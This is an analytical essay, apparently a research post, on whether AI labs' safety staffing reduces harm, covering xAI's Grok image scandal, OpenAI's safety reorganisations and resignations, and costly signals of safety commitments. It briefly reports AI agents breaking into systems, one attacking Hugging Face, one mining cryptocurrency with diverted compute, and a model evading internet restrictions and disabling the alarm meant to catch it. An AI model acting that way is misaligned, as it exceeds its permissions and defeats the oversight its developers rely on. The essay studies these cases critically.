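Among the six labs with a staff figure, the ones with more staff have better grades. With McAleese's estimate for OpenAI, no lab has a better grade than one with more staff. If staff numbers and grades were unrelated, a pattern this consistent would occur only about once in 360 tries. With Mentat's figure instead, there is a small exception, because OpenAI has the most staff but a worse grade than Anthropic.

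The pattern is weaker than it looks because the staff numbers cover different kinds of work. Z.ai's product safety staff aren't comparable with McAleese's researchers, and the figure for Meta covers one research group and leaves out its large moderation workforce. Counting moderators would probably give Meta the most staff, even though it has one of the worst grades. Figures for the three labs that lack them could also strengthen the pattern or weaken it. For example, if Mistral turned out to have 20 safety staff, its F would look odd beside Z.ai's C−.

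The grades also measure more than harm. They cover nine indicators, including four sets of safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, military use, and the record of incidents. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Military use counted against Anthropic in particular because of a reported link between Claude and a US strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. A larger safety team would not necessarily change a lab's military contracts.

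xAI and Mistral both received failing grades. Reviewers criticised xAI for the mass production of sexual images, including images of minors. Mistral performed very poorly on the safety benchmarks, but the incident the Future of Life Institute lists for it is hackers' theft of 450 collections of the company's code and data. Mistral's F therefore reflects how its models behave in tests, and is little evidence that they have hurt anyone.

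DeepSeek also did badly on the benchmarks, and it left a database of more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to the public. The researchers who found it had to guess employees' contact details because DeepSeek had no security contact. Someone closed the database within about half an hour, so the company could act quickly once it knew of the problem. A security contact takes very little staff time, so the lack of one suggests that nobody was responsible for the job, whatever the size of the team.

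Z.ai is weak evidence against the importance of headcount. It has a little over ten safety staff and received a C−, not far below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its listed incident is a warning from a Chinese government centre that its chatbot app collected more information than users had authorised. But Z.ai probably attracts less scrutiny from English-speaking journalists and fewer lawsuits from US families than OpenAI does, so harms involving its products could easily have gone unreported.

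Finally, the reviewers knew something about the labs' staffing. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommended that it "build a substantial safety team". They also slightly raised Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades for safety frameworks, which the index grades separately, because both labs have dedicated safety teams. The Current Harms grades don't explicitly include team size, but a reviewer who knows that a lab has hardly any safety staff may judge its incidents more harshly.

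### Did the small team cause the harm?

At xAI, the timing suggests that decisions by the company's leaders mattered more than the number of safety staff. Grok's output on X rose 14-fold within days around New Year, after xAI opened the editing tools to everyone on X and Musk advertised them. There is no sign that the AI safety team changed size around that time. Output fell after 8 January because X restricted the feature, before new safety staff could have made much difference. Engineers had to build the restriction, but the company evidently had enough of them to do it in a week or two.

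Some of the safeguards would also have taken almost no work. Virginia alleges that xAI instructed Grok in writing to "assume good intent", and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. One person could have rewritten those instructions in an afternoon. Virginia's attorney general argues that the weak safeguards at Musk's companies were deliberate.

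If that is right, what the leadership wanted caused both the small team and the weak safeguards. An owner who sees restrictions as censorship will hire few people to write them and ignore the people he does hire. The company also had a commercial reason to accept the risk. Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% between 1 and 19 January from the same period in December. In that case, forcing xAI to hire 40 safety researchers without changing anything else would have produced more warnings but might not have reduced the number of images.

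Meta may be another example. Court filings allege that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. Meta calls this account inaccurate and selective. If the allegation is true, the case resembles the warnings at X more than a staff shortage, and Meta could afford as many safety staff as it wanted.

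Still, some of what went wrong at xAI does look like a shortage of people. If xAI had had a proper safety team, X's safety staff would have known whom to contact there. Engineers could have replaced filters that recognised only known images. Moderators could have removed more of the images of children before the middle of January, and someone could have completed the reports to NCMEC. Limiting the damage required staff, although preventing the flood of images in the first place required a decision by the company's leaders. A small team can also be a weakness that causes no visible harm until the company launches something risky.

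Comparisons between labs are harder to interpret than the sequence of events at one lab. First, labs with more users have more incidents. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the Future of Life Institute lists five cases in which it allegedly contributed to deaths. A chatbot with a hundredth of the users would most likely have had none, even if it was just as dangerous per conversation. A raw count of lawsuits therefore makes OpenAI look worse than small labs, although the rate makes no difference to the harm suffered by the families in those cases.

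A lab's efforts to find problems also affect how many become public. Suppose one lab has 20 serious incidents and another has 40. If the first finds and publishes 80% of its incidents and the second only 10%, the public will hear of 16 at the first lab and four at the second. Anthropic is the clearest real example, because it published its own account of the four break-ins by Claude. In 2025 it also discovered and disclosed an espionage campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 targets. Alibaba disclosed in a research paper that one of its agents had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. The company's firewall, rather than the research team, detected the problem.

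Grok posted its images on a social network, where anyone could count them, so the count did not depend on xAI's small safety team looking for them. But a lab with two or three safety staff might notice very little private misuse, such as someone asking for help with a cyberattack. The absence of reports of private misuse from xAI is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Harm can also lead labs to hire more safety staff. xAI advertised safety jobs after the scandal, and OpenAI brought in mental health and behavioural experts after the shooting in Canada. Someone who counted staff only after these events could find that labs with more safety staff had caused more harm, and wrongly conclude that the extra staff led to the harm.

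Only six of the nine labs have any staff figure, which is too few for any statistical method to separate these explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades, but they also publish more about their models and do more safety research than most of the others. Either difference could explain part of the gap in grades, and both come mostly from the same priorities that lead a company to hire safety staff.

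Changes within a single company are better evidence, because its owner, users and products vary less from month to month than they do between companies. The best case so far is X in 2022 and 2023, when responses to users' reports slowed after the company cut its trust and safety staff. That case and the slow clean-up in January 2026 make it fairly likely that having too few staff worsens everyday harms by delaying the response. The evidence that a small team causes such harms in the first place is much weaker. A very small team is still a useful warning sign, because it often reflects the same priorities that lead a company to release unsafe products.

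### Catastrophic harms

None of this shows whether small teams make catastrophic harms more likely. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used a frontier model to carry out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and no lab has permanently lost control of a model. Without such events, researchers can't test whether they happen more often at labs with smaller safety teams.

The lack of a catastrophe isn't very reassuring either. Nine labs over roughly three years make 27 lab-years. By a standard rule of thumb, something that hasn't happened in 27 tries could plausibly have a rate as high as 3 ÷ 27, or about 11% per lab per year. The true rate could be far lower, but this record alone isn't enough to establish that. The models in those years were also weaker than the ones labs will release next.

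The nearest evidence comes from smaller failures of control, such as the intrusions by OpenAI's agents and the Claude models. These happened at two of the labs with the most safety staff, but those labs also build some of the most capable models, and an agent has to be fairly capable to break into a real system. The incidents therefore don't show that safety staff cause such failures. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during tests of what its models could do. A lab that never ran such tests could not have had those incidents, and would know less about its models. The Current Harms grades don't help here, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Medicare breach and Anthropic's disclosures became public.

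A lab's preparations show more directly whether its team is large enough for these risks. The index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities, including no results on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model after a dangerous test result. Two or three people could hardly have run all the tests that larger labs run, so a lack of staff may well explain the missing results. But one person could have written the missing procedure, if the company's leaders were willing to follow it.

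## Does a lab need a separate safety team?

Musk responded to the reports about xAI by arguing that a lab doesn't need a safety team. In February 2026 he wrote that everyone's job is safety, and gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples. According to MEXC, he argued that they make the safest cars and rockets in the world, though neither has a massive independent safety department. He said separate safety departments were often "fake", had no real power over the product and existed to "assuage the concerns of outsiders". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi cited this reply as one of his reasons for thinking the safety situation at xAI was quite bad.

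Musk was defending his own company, but OpenAI made a more careful version of the argument five months later, when it put its safety teams under a research executive.

### The case for spreading the work

Much safety work is hard to separate from building the model. Safety training affects how helpful a model is, so the people working on safety and helpfulness need to work closely together. Safety researchers who sit with the training team also hear about risky plans while they are still easy to change. If someone objects to a batch of training data before a 90-day run, filtering it might take a few days. If a separate team finds the resulting fault after the run, the lab has to retrain part of the model or add an output filter, and by then it may have announced a launch date.

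OpenAI's Mark Chen explained the change to staff in July 2026 by saying that safety would enter the main decisions about models, products and releases earlier and more directly, 苗 reports. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

A separate department can also make everyone else less careful. Engineers who expect a safety team to catch problems have less reason to look for them, and a team that sees only finished models knows little about how colleagues made them. Google DeepMind has a core safety team but also shares the work with many others across Google.

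### Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's two examples support him less than he suggested, because both companies employ safety specialists. Teslarati quotes a Tesla job listing for an ergonomist on the "Ergonomics and Equipment Safety Functional Support Team" at its Fremont factory. Bill Gerstenmaier, who had run human spaceflight at NASA for years, became SpaceX's vice-president for build and flight reliability in 2021. These units may well be small relative to the workforce, so Musk could be literally correct that neither company has a massive independent department, but both assign some safety work to specialists rather than leaving it only as a shared duty.

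They also answer to powerful outside regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate a car for defects and order a recall. After one such investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to change its Autopilot driver-assistance software. SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch, and in July 2024 the agency grounded its Falcon 9 rocket for about two weeks after a failure in flight. NASA spent years reviewing the company's Crew Dragon capsule before certifying it to carry astronauts routinely. No agency had to approve Grok's image editor before xAI released it to everyone on X.

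SpaceX had poor results where it did rely on individual responsibility. A 2023 Reuters investigation, *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*, documented at least 600 workplace injuries that had not been public. Former employees said the company expected workers to protect themselves.

Outside regulation may not last either. *Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by Democratic staff on the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, set out to estimate how much legal liability Musk might avoid through his government post. The memo is partisan, but a company that relies on its regulator for safety has a problem if its owner gains influence over that regulator.

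Musk seems to accept that AI developers need an outside check, even if "everyone's job is safety." By July 2026, he wanted rival labs to review frontier models before release, with the government as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

### Why the people shipping a product shouldn't judge it alone

Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of causing $400 million of harm, and a month's delay would let staff find and fix the fault. The expected harm is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million. The delay would cost the company $4 million in lost sales.

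Waiting is clearly better for the public. If lawsuits, fines and lost customers would make the company bear 25% of the harm, its expected loss is $5 million. The delay would cost $4 million, so waiting is slightly better for the company too. But a product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's user numbers feels the full cost of the delay and very little of a lawsuit that arrives in three years. If she counts only a tenth of the company's expected loss, she compares $0.5 million with $4 million and launches.

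She doesn't have to be reckless to do this. Nobody knows in advance that the chance is 5%, and a person who wants to launch can easily persuade herself that it's 1%.

A safety reviewer has the opposite bias. Someone whose only task is to prevent harm loses nothing from a delay and may hold up a launch over a trivial risk. So a lab needs a way to appeal a safety veto to someone responsible for both safety and the launch, such as the chief executive or the board. That person has to hear the safety case from staff whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

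Having safety staff isn't enough to meet this condition. NASA had safety staff when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them.

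The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and couldn't do detailed analyses of its own. It recommended an independent technical authority with the following powers:

- to set the technical requirements, and be the only body that could waive them
- to decide what counted as an abnormal event
- to verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch

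NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the cost of the programme.

At an AI lab, the requirements would be the limits in its safety framework, and a waiver would be permission to release a model that had crossed one of them. Under the board's design, the executive who wants the release could not grant that permission. Inflection AI's written policy from 2023 included part of this design, since its safety team did not answer to product teams and could force a delay. But a lab runs thousands of experiments a year, and requiring an independent authority to approve each one would slow all its work, including safety research. The board's rules suit releases, large training runs and changes to an agent's access much better than daily research.

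In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, adapts a model common in banking that combines shared and separate responsibility. Research and product teams are the first line, since they create the risks and manage them day to day. The second line consists of specialists who set the rules, advise the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board rather than to management.

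"Everyone's job is safety" describes only the first of these lines. OpenAI's safety researchers could do excellent first-line work inside the research organisation, but someone else would still have to challenge that organisation when it wanted to launch. Because Glaese is in charge of both research and safety, she can settle a disagreement between them without it reaching the chief executive. OpenAI also has other bodies at or above her level, including a Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee. How well the arrangement works depends on what those bodies are told and how often they say no.

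Banks' experience with the three lines model suggests some caution. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said the model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. A lab could copy the whole structure and have the same problem. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI reportedly overruled staff who had recommended calling the police.

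### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has tried separate safety teams more often than any other lab, and has closed most of them.

| Team | Period | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI more intelligent than people | OpenAI closed it when its leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on readiness for AGI | OpenAI closed it; its senior adviser left |
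| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Keeping AGI work true to OpenAI's mission | OpenAI moved its members to other teams |
| Preparedness | From 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Disputed |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the company's Superalignment team with Jan Leike, and OpenAI publicly promised the team a share of its computing power. But when the two resigned, Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare reports. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more AGI safety researchers who had left the company, including the co-founder John Schulman.

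OpenAI's Superalignment team had a name, famous leaders and a mission, but other people controlled its chips. NASA's safety staff similarly lacked control over their money. This lack of control over resources is a better explanation for what happened to Superalignment than Lawfare's conclusion that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The company still had its Preparedness team, which existed to assess such risks.

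Mission Alignment was much smaller, with seven people according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. 苗 describes it as Superalignment's successor, though its purpose was broader and less technical. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became OpenAI's "chief futurist", but he left the company in July 2026. The team's end makes little difference to OpenAI's total safety staff. It matters more as part of a pattern, because few of the company's safety teams have lasted two years.

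Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left in July, as Chen put the safety teams under Glaese. 苗 counts him as the sixth senior safety figure to leave in two years. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Stan notes that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years. It's unclear why the company needed a second merger if the first had already brought safety into decisions early enough.

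The Preparedness team had also changed leaders several times. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

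*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both sides of a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and had described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Nobody appears to have lost a job. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

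The two accounts mostly agree on who does the safety work but differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters because some dangers involve more than one specialty. The Hugging Face attack was both a hacking incident and a loss of control, so a cyber specialist and a self-improvement specialist could each have assumed it was the other's responsibility. OpenAI may have lost very little if Jain has the staff to combine their findings and the authority to stop a launch. But if she only receives three separate reports, Constantin is right that no single team has the whole picture any more.

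### What departures can show

The number of resignations at a lab is weak evidence about its safety work. At 12% annual turnover, an ordinary rate for a technology company, a lab with 200 safety staff loses 24 of them a year. A few of those will probably write about leaving, while staff who are content rarely write publicly about staying. Some leave for reasons that have little to do with how the lab manages risk. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026, he cited several "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry.

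Specific claims by people who saw the work are more useful. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, had drafted much of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (Il Post, 2026) calls him the head of safety systems, but Heidecke held that job, followed by Jain. In *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson argued that OpenAI released systems and then strengthened its safeguards when problems appeared, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

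Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, reports that an OpenAI safety employee who resigned wanted labs to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy. Redundancy means several protections that can each prevent an accident alone. If software misses one dangerous action in ten and a human observer misses one in five, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one in 50. The second protection adds almost nothing if the same trick fools both.

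Robinson's example was an OpenAI training exercise in which a model got round its restrictions on internet access and disabled the first layer of protection, the system that was supposed to raise the alarm. The second layer worked that time, because a person noticed after three minutes and stepped in, but a model can do a lot in three minutes.

The same arithmetic applies to an organisation. Two reviewers who both report to the person running the launch are not independent, because that person can overrule them both. This is probably the best argument for a separate team, and it holds even if everyone at the lab has good intentions.

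Robinson also said that in three and a half years he never had a colleague with safety experience from another industry, such as nuclear power, finance or airports. OpenAI could refute that by naming one. In Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a spokesperson replied more generally that the company made sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. Both statements could be true, because a lab can pause when it sees a problem and still have too few safety layers to see every problem in time.

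Critics of such essays suspect the writers' motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes readers who wanted anyone resigning for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. That rule would be reasonable, though a former employee who still owns shares usually loses money by damaging the company. It is harder to explain why Robinson hadn't pushed for these changes from inside. He wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for them, but that he and his colleagues were so busy that they rarely had time to consider large changes. If so, OpenAI's safety staff had too little time for their jobs as well as too little independence.

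Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was more dramatic but is harder to evaluate. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes him a better witness than most, and he accused them of gambling with people's lives. But his warning mainly concerned future systems, and outsiders can't check it against events on his team. Its clearest effect was on the public debate. Сизов reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented a plan to develop AI more cautiously after Coxon's comments, and AI leaders signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of the month.

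A dismissal is different, because the company chose it. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no details, and that it did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR, which was examining the incident.

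Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, gave their side. Each case was different:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He said the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for dangerous plans. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.
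- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she reported it within minutes.

They also denied leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. Achiam, who has left the company, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose secrets, but said the type of information mattered a great deal and OpenAI had not said what type was involved.

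The three wrote in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Whoever is right in the dispute, staff who deal with outside auditors need to know in advance what they may share, or the careful ones will share nothing. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its work from within the company.

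### Whether safety staff should work at labs at all

On 8 October 2026, a week after news of the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged staff who cared about safety to quit. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had earlier called on labs to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Miles Brundage had already left OpenAI's AGI Readiness work in 2024 because he thought he could be "more effective externally", as PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports.

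People who leave a lab can criticise it freely, and their names no longer make its launches look more responsible than they are. But some safety work can only happen inside a lab. Before his dismissal, Korbak was investigating why OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. That work requires access that labs rarely give to outsiders.

The people who resign may also be those most likely to oppose a dangerous launch. Suppose 20 people on a team of 40 would oppose one. If 15 of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not, opposition falls from half the team to an eighth. A large group leaving together could force a lab to change course, since experienced researchers are hard to replace, but the departures of 2024 to 2026 mostly came a few at a time. Bengio's advice therefore seems right for people with no influence over decisions,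 but doubtful for those who can still delay a launch or see evidence that outsiders will not.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a model can write a persuasive email without any information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so the main defences have to be outside the model, such as in email filters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani called for institutional reform and described society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

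This argument is convincing for fraud, where banks and email providers see things that a lab can't. It is less convincing for Grok's image editor, because one company could have restricted it before launch, while victims could do little except complain afterwards. Outside institutions also can't do much about an agent that escapes during a lab's internal tests, because they may not know it exists.

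But they can change how much a lab gains by listening to its safety staff. In the earlier example, the company would pay for a quarter of the harm, so a separate team with access to the board could have persuaded it to wait a month. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth, its expected loss would be $2 million, half the cost of waiting. A board that considered only its shareholders would then launch, however independent the safety team was, unless a court or regulator made the company pay more.

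## What separates a safety team from a promise in a speech or book?

A lab's leaders know whether they would delay a launch at their safety team's request. Outsiders don't, and a speech about the dangers of AI does little to help them find out, because the head of a careless lab can give the same speech just as easily. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them requires no sacrifice and doesn't by itself change what anyone gains or loses.

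Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she wants the job that fits her ability, because she would be bored or overwhelmed in the other, she has no reason to lie and the company can simply ask her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the company will learn nothing by asking.

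Careful and careless labs both benefit if regulators, customers and the public think they are careful, so both will say they are.

### A speech and a contract compared

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change that belief:

P(careful | evidence) = P(careful) × P(evidence | careful) ÷ P(evidence)

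P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". P(evidence) is how often the evidence appears across all labs, careful and careless together.

If there are 50 careful labs and 50 careless ones, and 90% of each group give a speech about safety, an outsider hears 45 speeches from each group. The chance that a lab is careful, given that it made a speech, is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%, which is what the outsider already believed.

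Suppose a lab can sign a contract that lets an outside auditor inspect its safety work and publish the results. Signing earns the lab the trust of customers and regulators, which is worth $30 million to it. The auditor charges $10 million, and a published report of serious failings would cost the lab $100 million in lost business.

| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | $10 million | $10 million |
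| Chance of a report of serious failings | 5% | 60% |
| Expected loss from such a report | $5 million | $60 million |
| Value of being trusted | $30 million | $30 million |
| Expected gain or loss from signing | +$15 million | −$40 million |

Only the careful lab has a reason to sign. Real labs misjudge their own failings, so suppose that 80% of 50 careful labs and 20% of 50 careless labs sign. Then 40 of the 50 labs that sign are careful, and a signature raises the chance that a lab is careful from 50% to 80%. Only 10 of the 50 labs that don't sign are careful, so a refusal lowers the chance to 20%.

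The result depends on how many labs we assume are careful to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 labs were careful, 8 careful labs and 18 careless ones would sign, and a signature would raise the chance that a lab is careful from 10% to just 31%.

The contract is informative because it costs a careless lab more than a careful one. A $20 million donation to a university's safety institute would be expensive but uninformative, because it would cost both labs the same. If it earned each lab $30 million of trust, both would donate.

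A signal can also stop working when the reward for sending it grows. If trust were worth $100 million, the careless lab would expect to gain $30 million by signing, so outsiders could no longer learn much from a signature. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar problem between countries, which it calls a power shift. More powerful AI could increase the gains from breaking a promise so much that today's penalties become trivial. By the same reasoning, a lab would have to make its commitments more costly to break as its models became more valuable.

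### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an action that is more informative to outsiders than words because it is expensive or hard to reverse. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), written by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It used four kinds of signal from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), in which the political scientist Quek derived them by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

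| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

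Quek also tested how credible people found these signals. All four kinds improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did better than a costless signal when the cost was low. If people judge labs in the same way, a token safety grant will convince almost nobody. But the experiments didn't test whether people were right to believe the signals.

A speech takes an hour of a leader's time and constrains the leader only if it contains a promise that someone could later catch them breaking. A book takes far longer to write, and the author can't get that time back, but a careless executive would spend just as much of it and might earn the same royalties. *The Coming Wave* is decent evidence that Suleyman had thought hard about AI risk, but much weaker evidence of how many safety staff he would hire.

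A published safety framework binds a lab more firmly than a speech or book, because it is in writing and describes the lab's own conduct. Its length and polish also used to show that the lab had invested expert work in it, since only people who understood the subject could write one. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, argues that generative AI has destroyed this kind of signal by making persuasive documents almost free to produce. Promises to pay if something goes wrong still work as signals, because a provider whose work is likely to fail can expect to pay more.

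A hired team is mainly an installment cost. The lab pays salaries every month, which a careless lab would rather not do. But Quek points out that a sender can often stop paying installments, and then needs some way to bind itself for the signal to be credible. If a lab announces a team of 40 people who each cost $500,000 a year, outsiders may treat this as a commitment of $20 million a year. But if the lab dissolves the team after three months, it has spent only $5 million. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it.

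A team is still better than a speech, because its members test models for as long as it exists and can tell others what they saw if the lab dismisses them. A lab could make the team a stronger signal of commitment by guaranteeing its budget for three years, or by agreeing that only the board can close it and that the board must publish its reasons if it does.

Reserved computing power is an installment cost too, because chips used for safety research can't be used for training or serving paying customers. It is even easier to take back than a team, since a manager can reassign chips in minutes without dismissing anyone. A lab would make a much stronger commitment by paying in advance for a cluster that outside safety researchers control.

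A contract with an outside auditor combines several kinds of commitment. The fees are installments, and the auditor's right to publish ties the lab's hands. A refundable deposit would add a reducible cost. For example, a lab might deposit $50 million and get back $10 million each year the auditor confirmed it had kept its promised safety staff. Patell and Guest propose something similar for governments, which would place assets in escrow with a third party and recover them only by keeping their word.

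Such deposits have limits. *Three Ceilings* notes that courts restrict contractual penalties that far exceed the actual loss, and that a promise to pay is worth no more than the provider's ability to pay. A lab that promised to cover the damage from a catastrophe could easily lack the money.

In the CSET report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. They treat the delay as an installment cost that showed restraint. Toner had no obvious interest in flattering Anthropic, since she was on the board of its main rival, OpenAI. Anthropic probably did lose customers by waiting. But the public learned of the delay only afterwards, and a company whose product wasn't ready could have given the same explanation.

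### Structures that are easy to undo

Outsiders can also assume that a safeguard will be hard to remove because it took a lot of effort to create. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Google spent two years setting up an outside ethics board with nine members. It collapsed within a week, after a campaign against one member led others to resign. The board also had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show it.

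A company's legal form lasts longer but may require very little. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman cited public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, as evidence that AI developers were taking precautions. His company, Inflection, was one. A public benefit corporation doesn't have to employ any safety staff, and under Delaware law, which governs many US start-ups, only shareholders can sue it for neglecting its purpose. Inflection's status also didn't stop most of its employees from leaving for Microsoft.

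Even a sincere commitment can lapse when the people behind it leave or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this a type shift. A government's signal may correctly show what it wants today, but what it wants can change later. Labs have the same problem. Suleyman was not trying to build a superintelligence in 2023, but by 2025 he was. A commitment that depends on one leader's convictions is therefore less reliable than one that would bind a successor.

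### Claims that outsiders can check

A costly promise is of little use if nobody can tell whether the lab has kept it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called on AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence. They thought many claims about AI were too vague to assess with the information companies made public. A promise to follow a particular written protocol for handling data is much easier to check than "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests," which is hard to disprove.

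Brundage and colleagues recommended outside auditors partly because labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. An auditor could inspect a safety team's payroll, calendar and access to computing power without publishing anyone's name or salary. They also described a method from the nuclear and aviation industries that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A lab might claim that it tests every model for biological weapons knowledge before release. The argument would be that qualified people with enough time would find a serious danger, and the evidence would include the testers' qualifications, the test dates and the results. If the records show that the testers had only two days, the evidence doesn't support the argument, even if there were many testers.

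### Six tests for a commitment

These ideas suggest six questions to ask about any safety commitment:

- Is it specific enough that a reader could describe what breaking it would look like?
- Does it have a date?
- Has the lab set aside money, staff or computing power for it?
- Is a named person responsible for it?
- Can outsiders check it?
- Would abandoning it cost the lab something?

A lab can tie a safety promise to an event instead of a calendar date. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes promises with a tripwire, such as a model's ability to guide a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, the developer must apply protections it chose in advance. This works only if someone tests for the tripwire and the developer can't redefine it once a model has crossed it.

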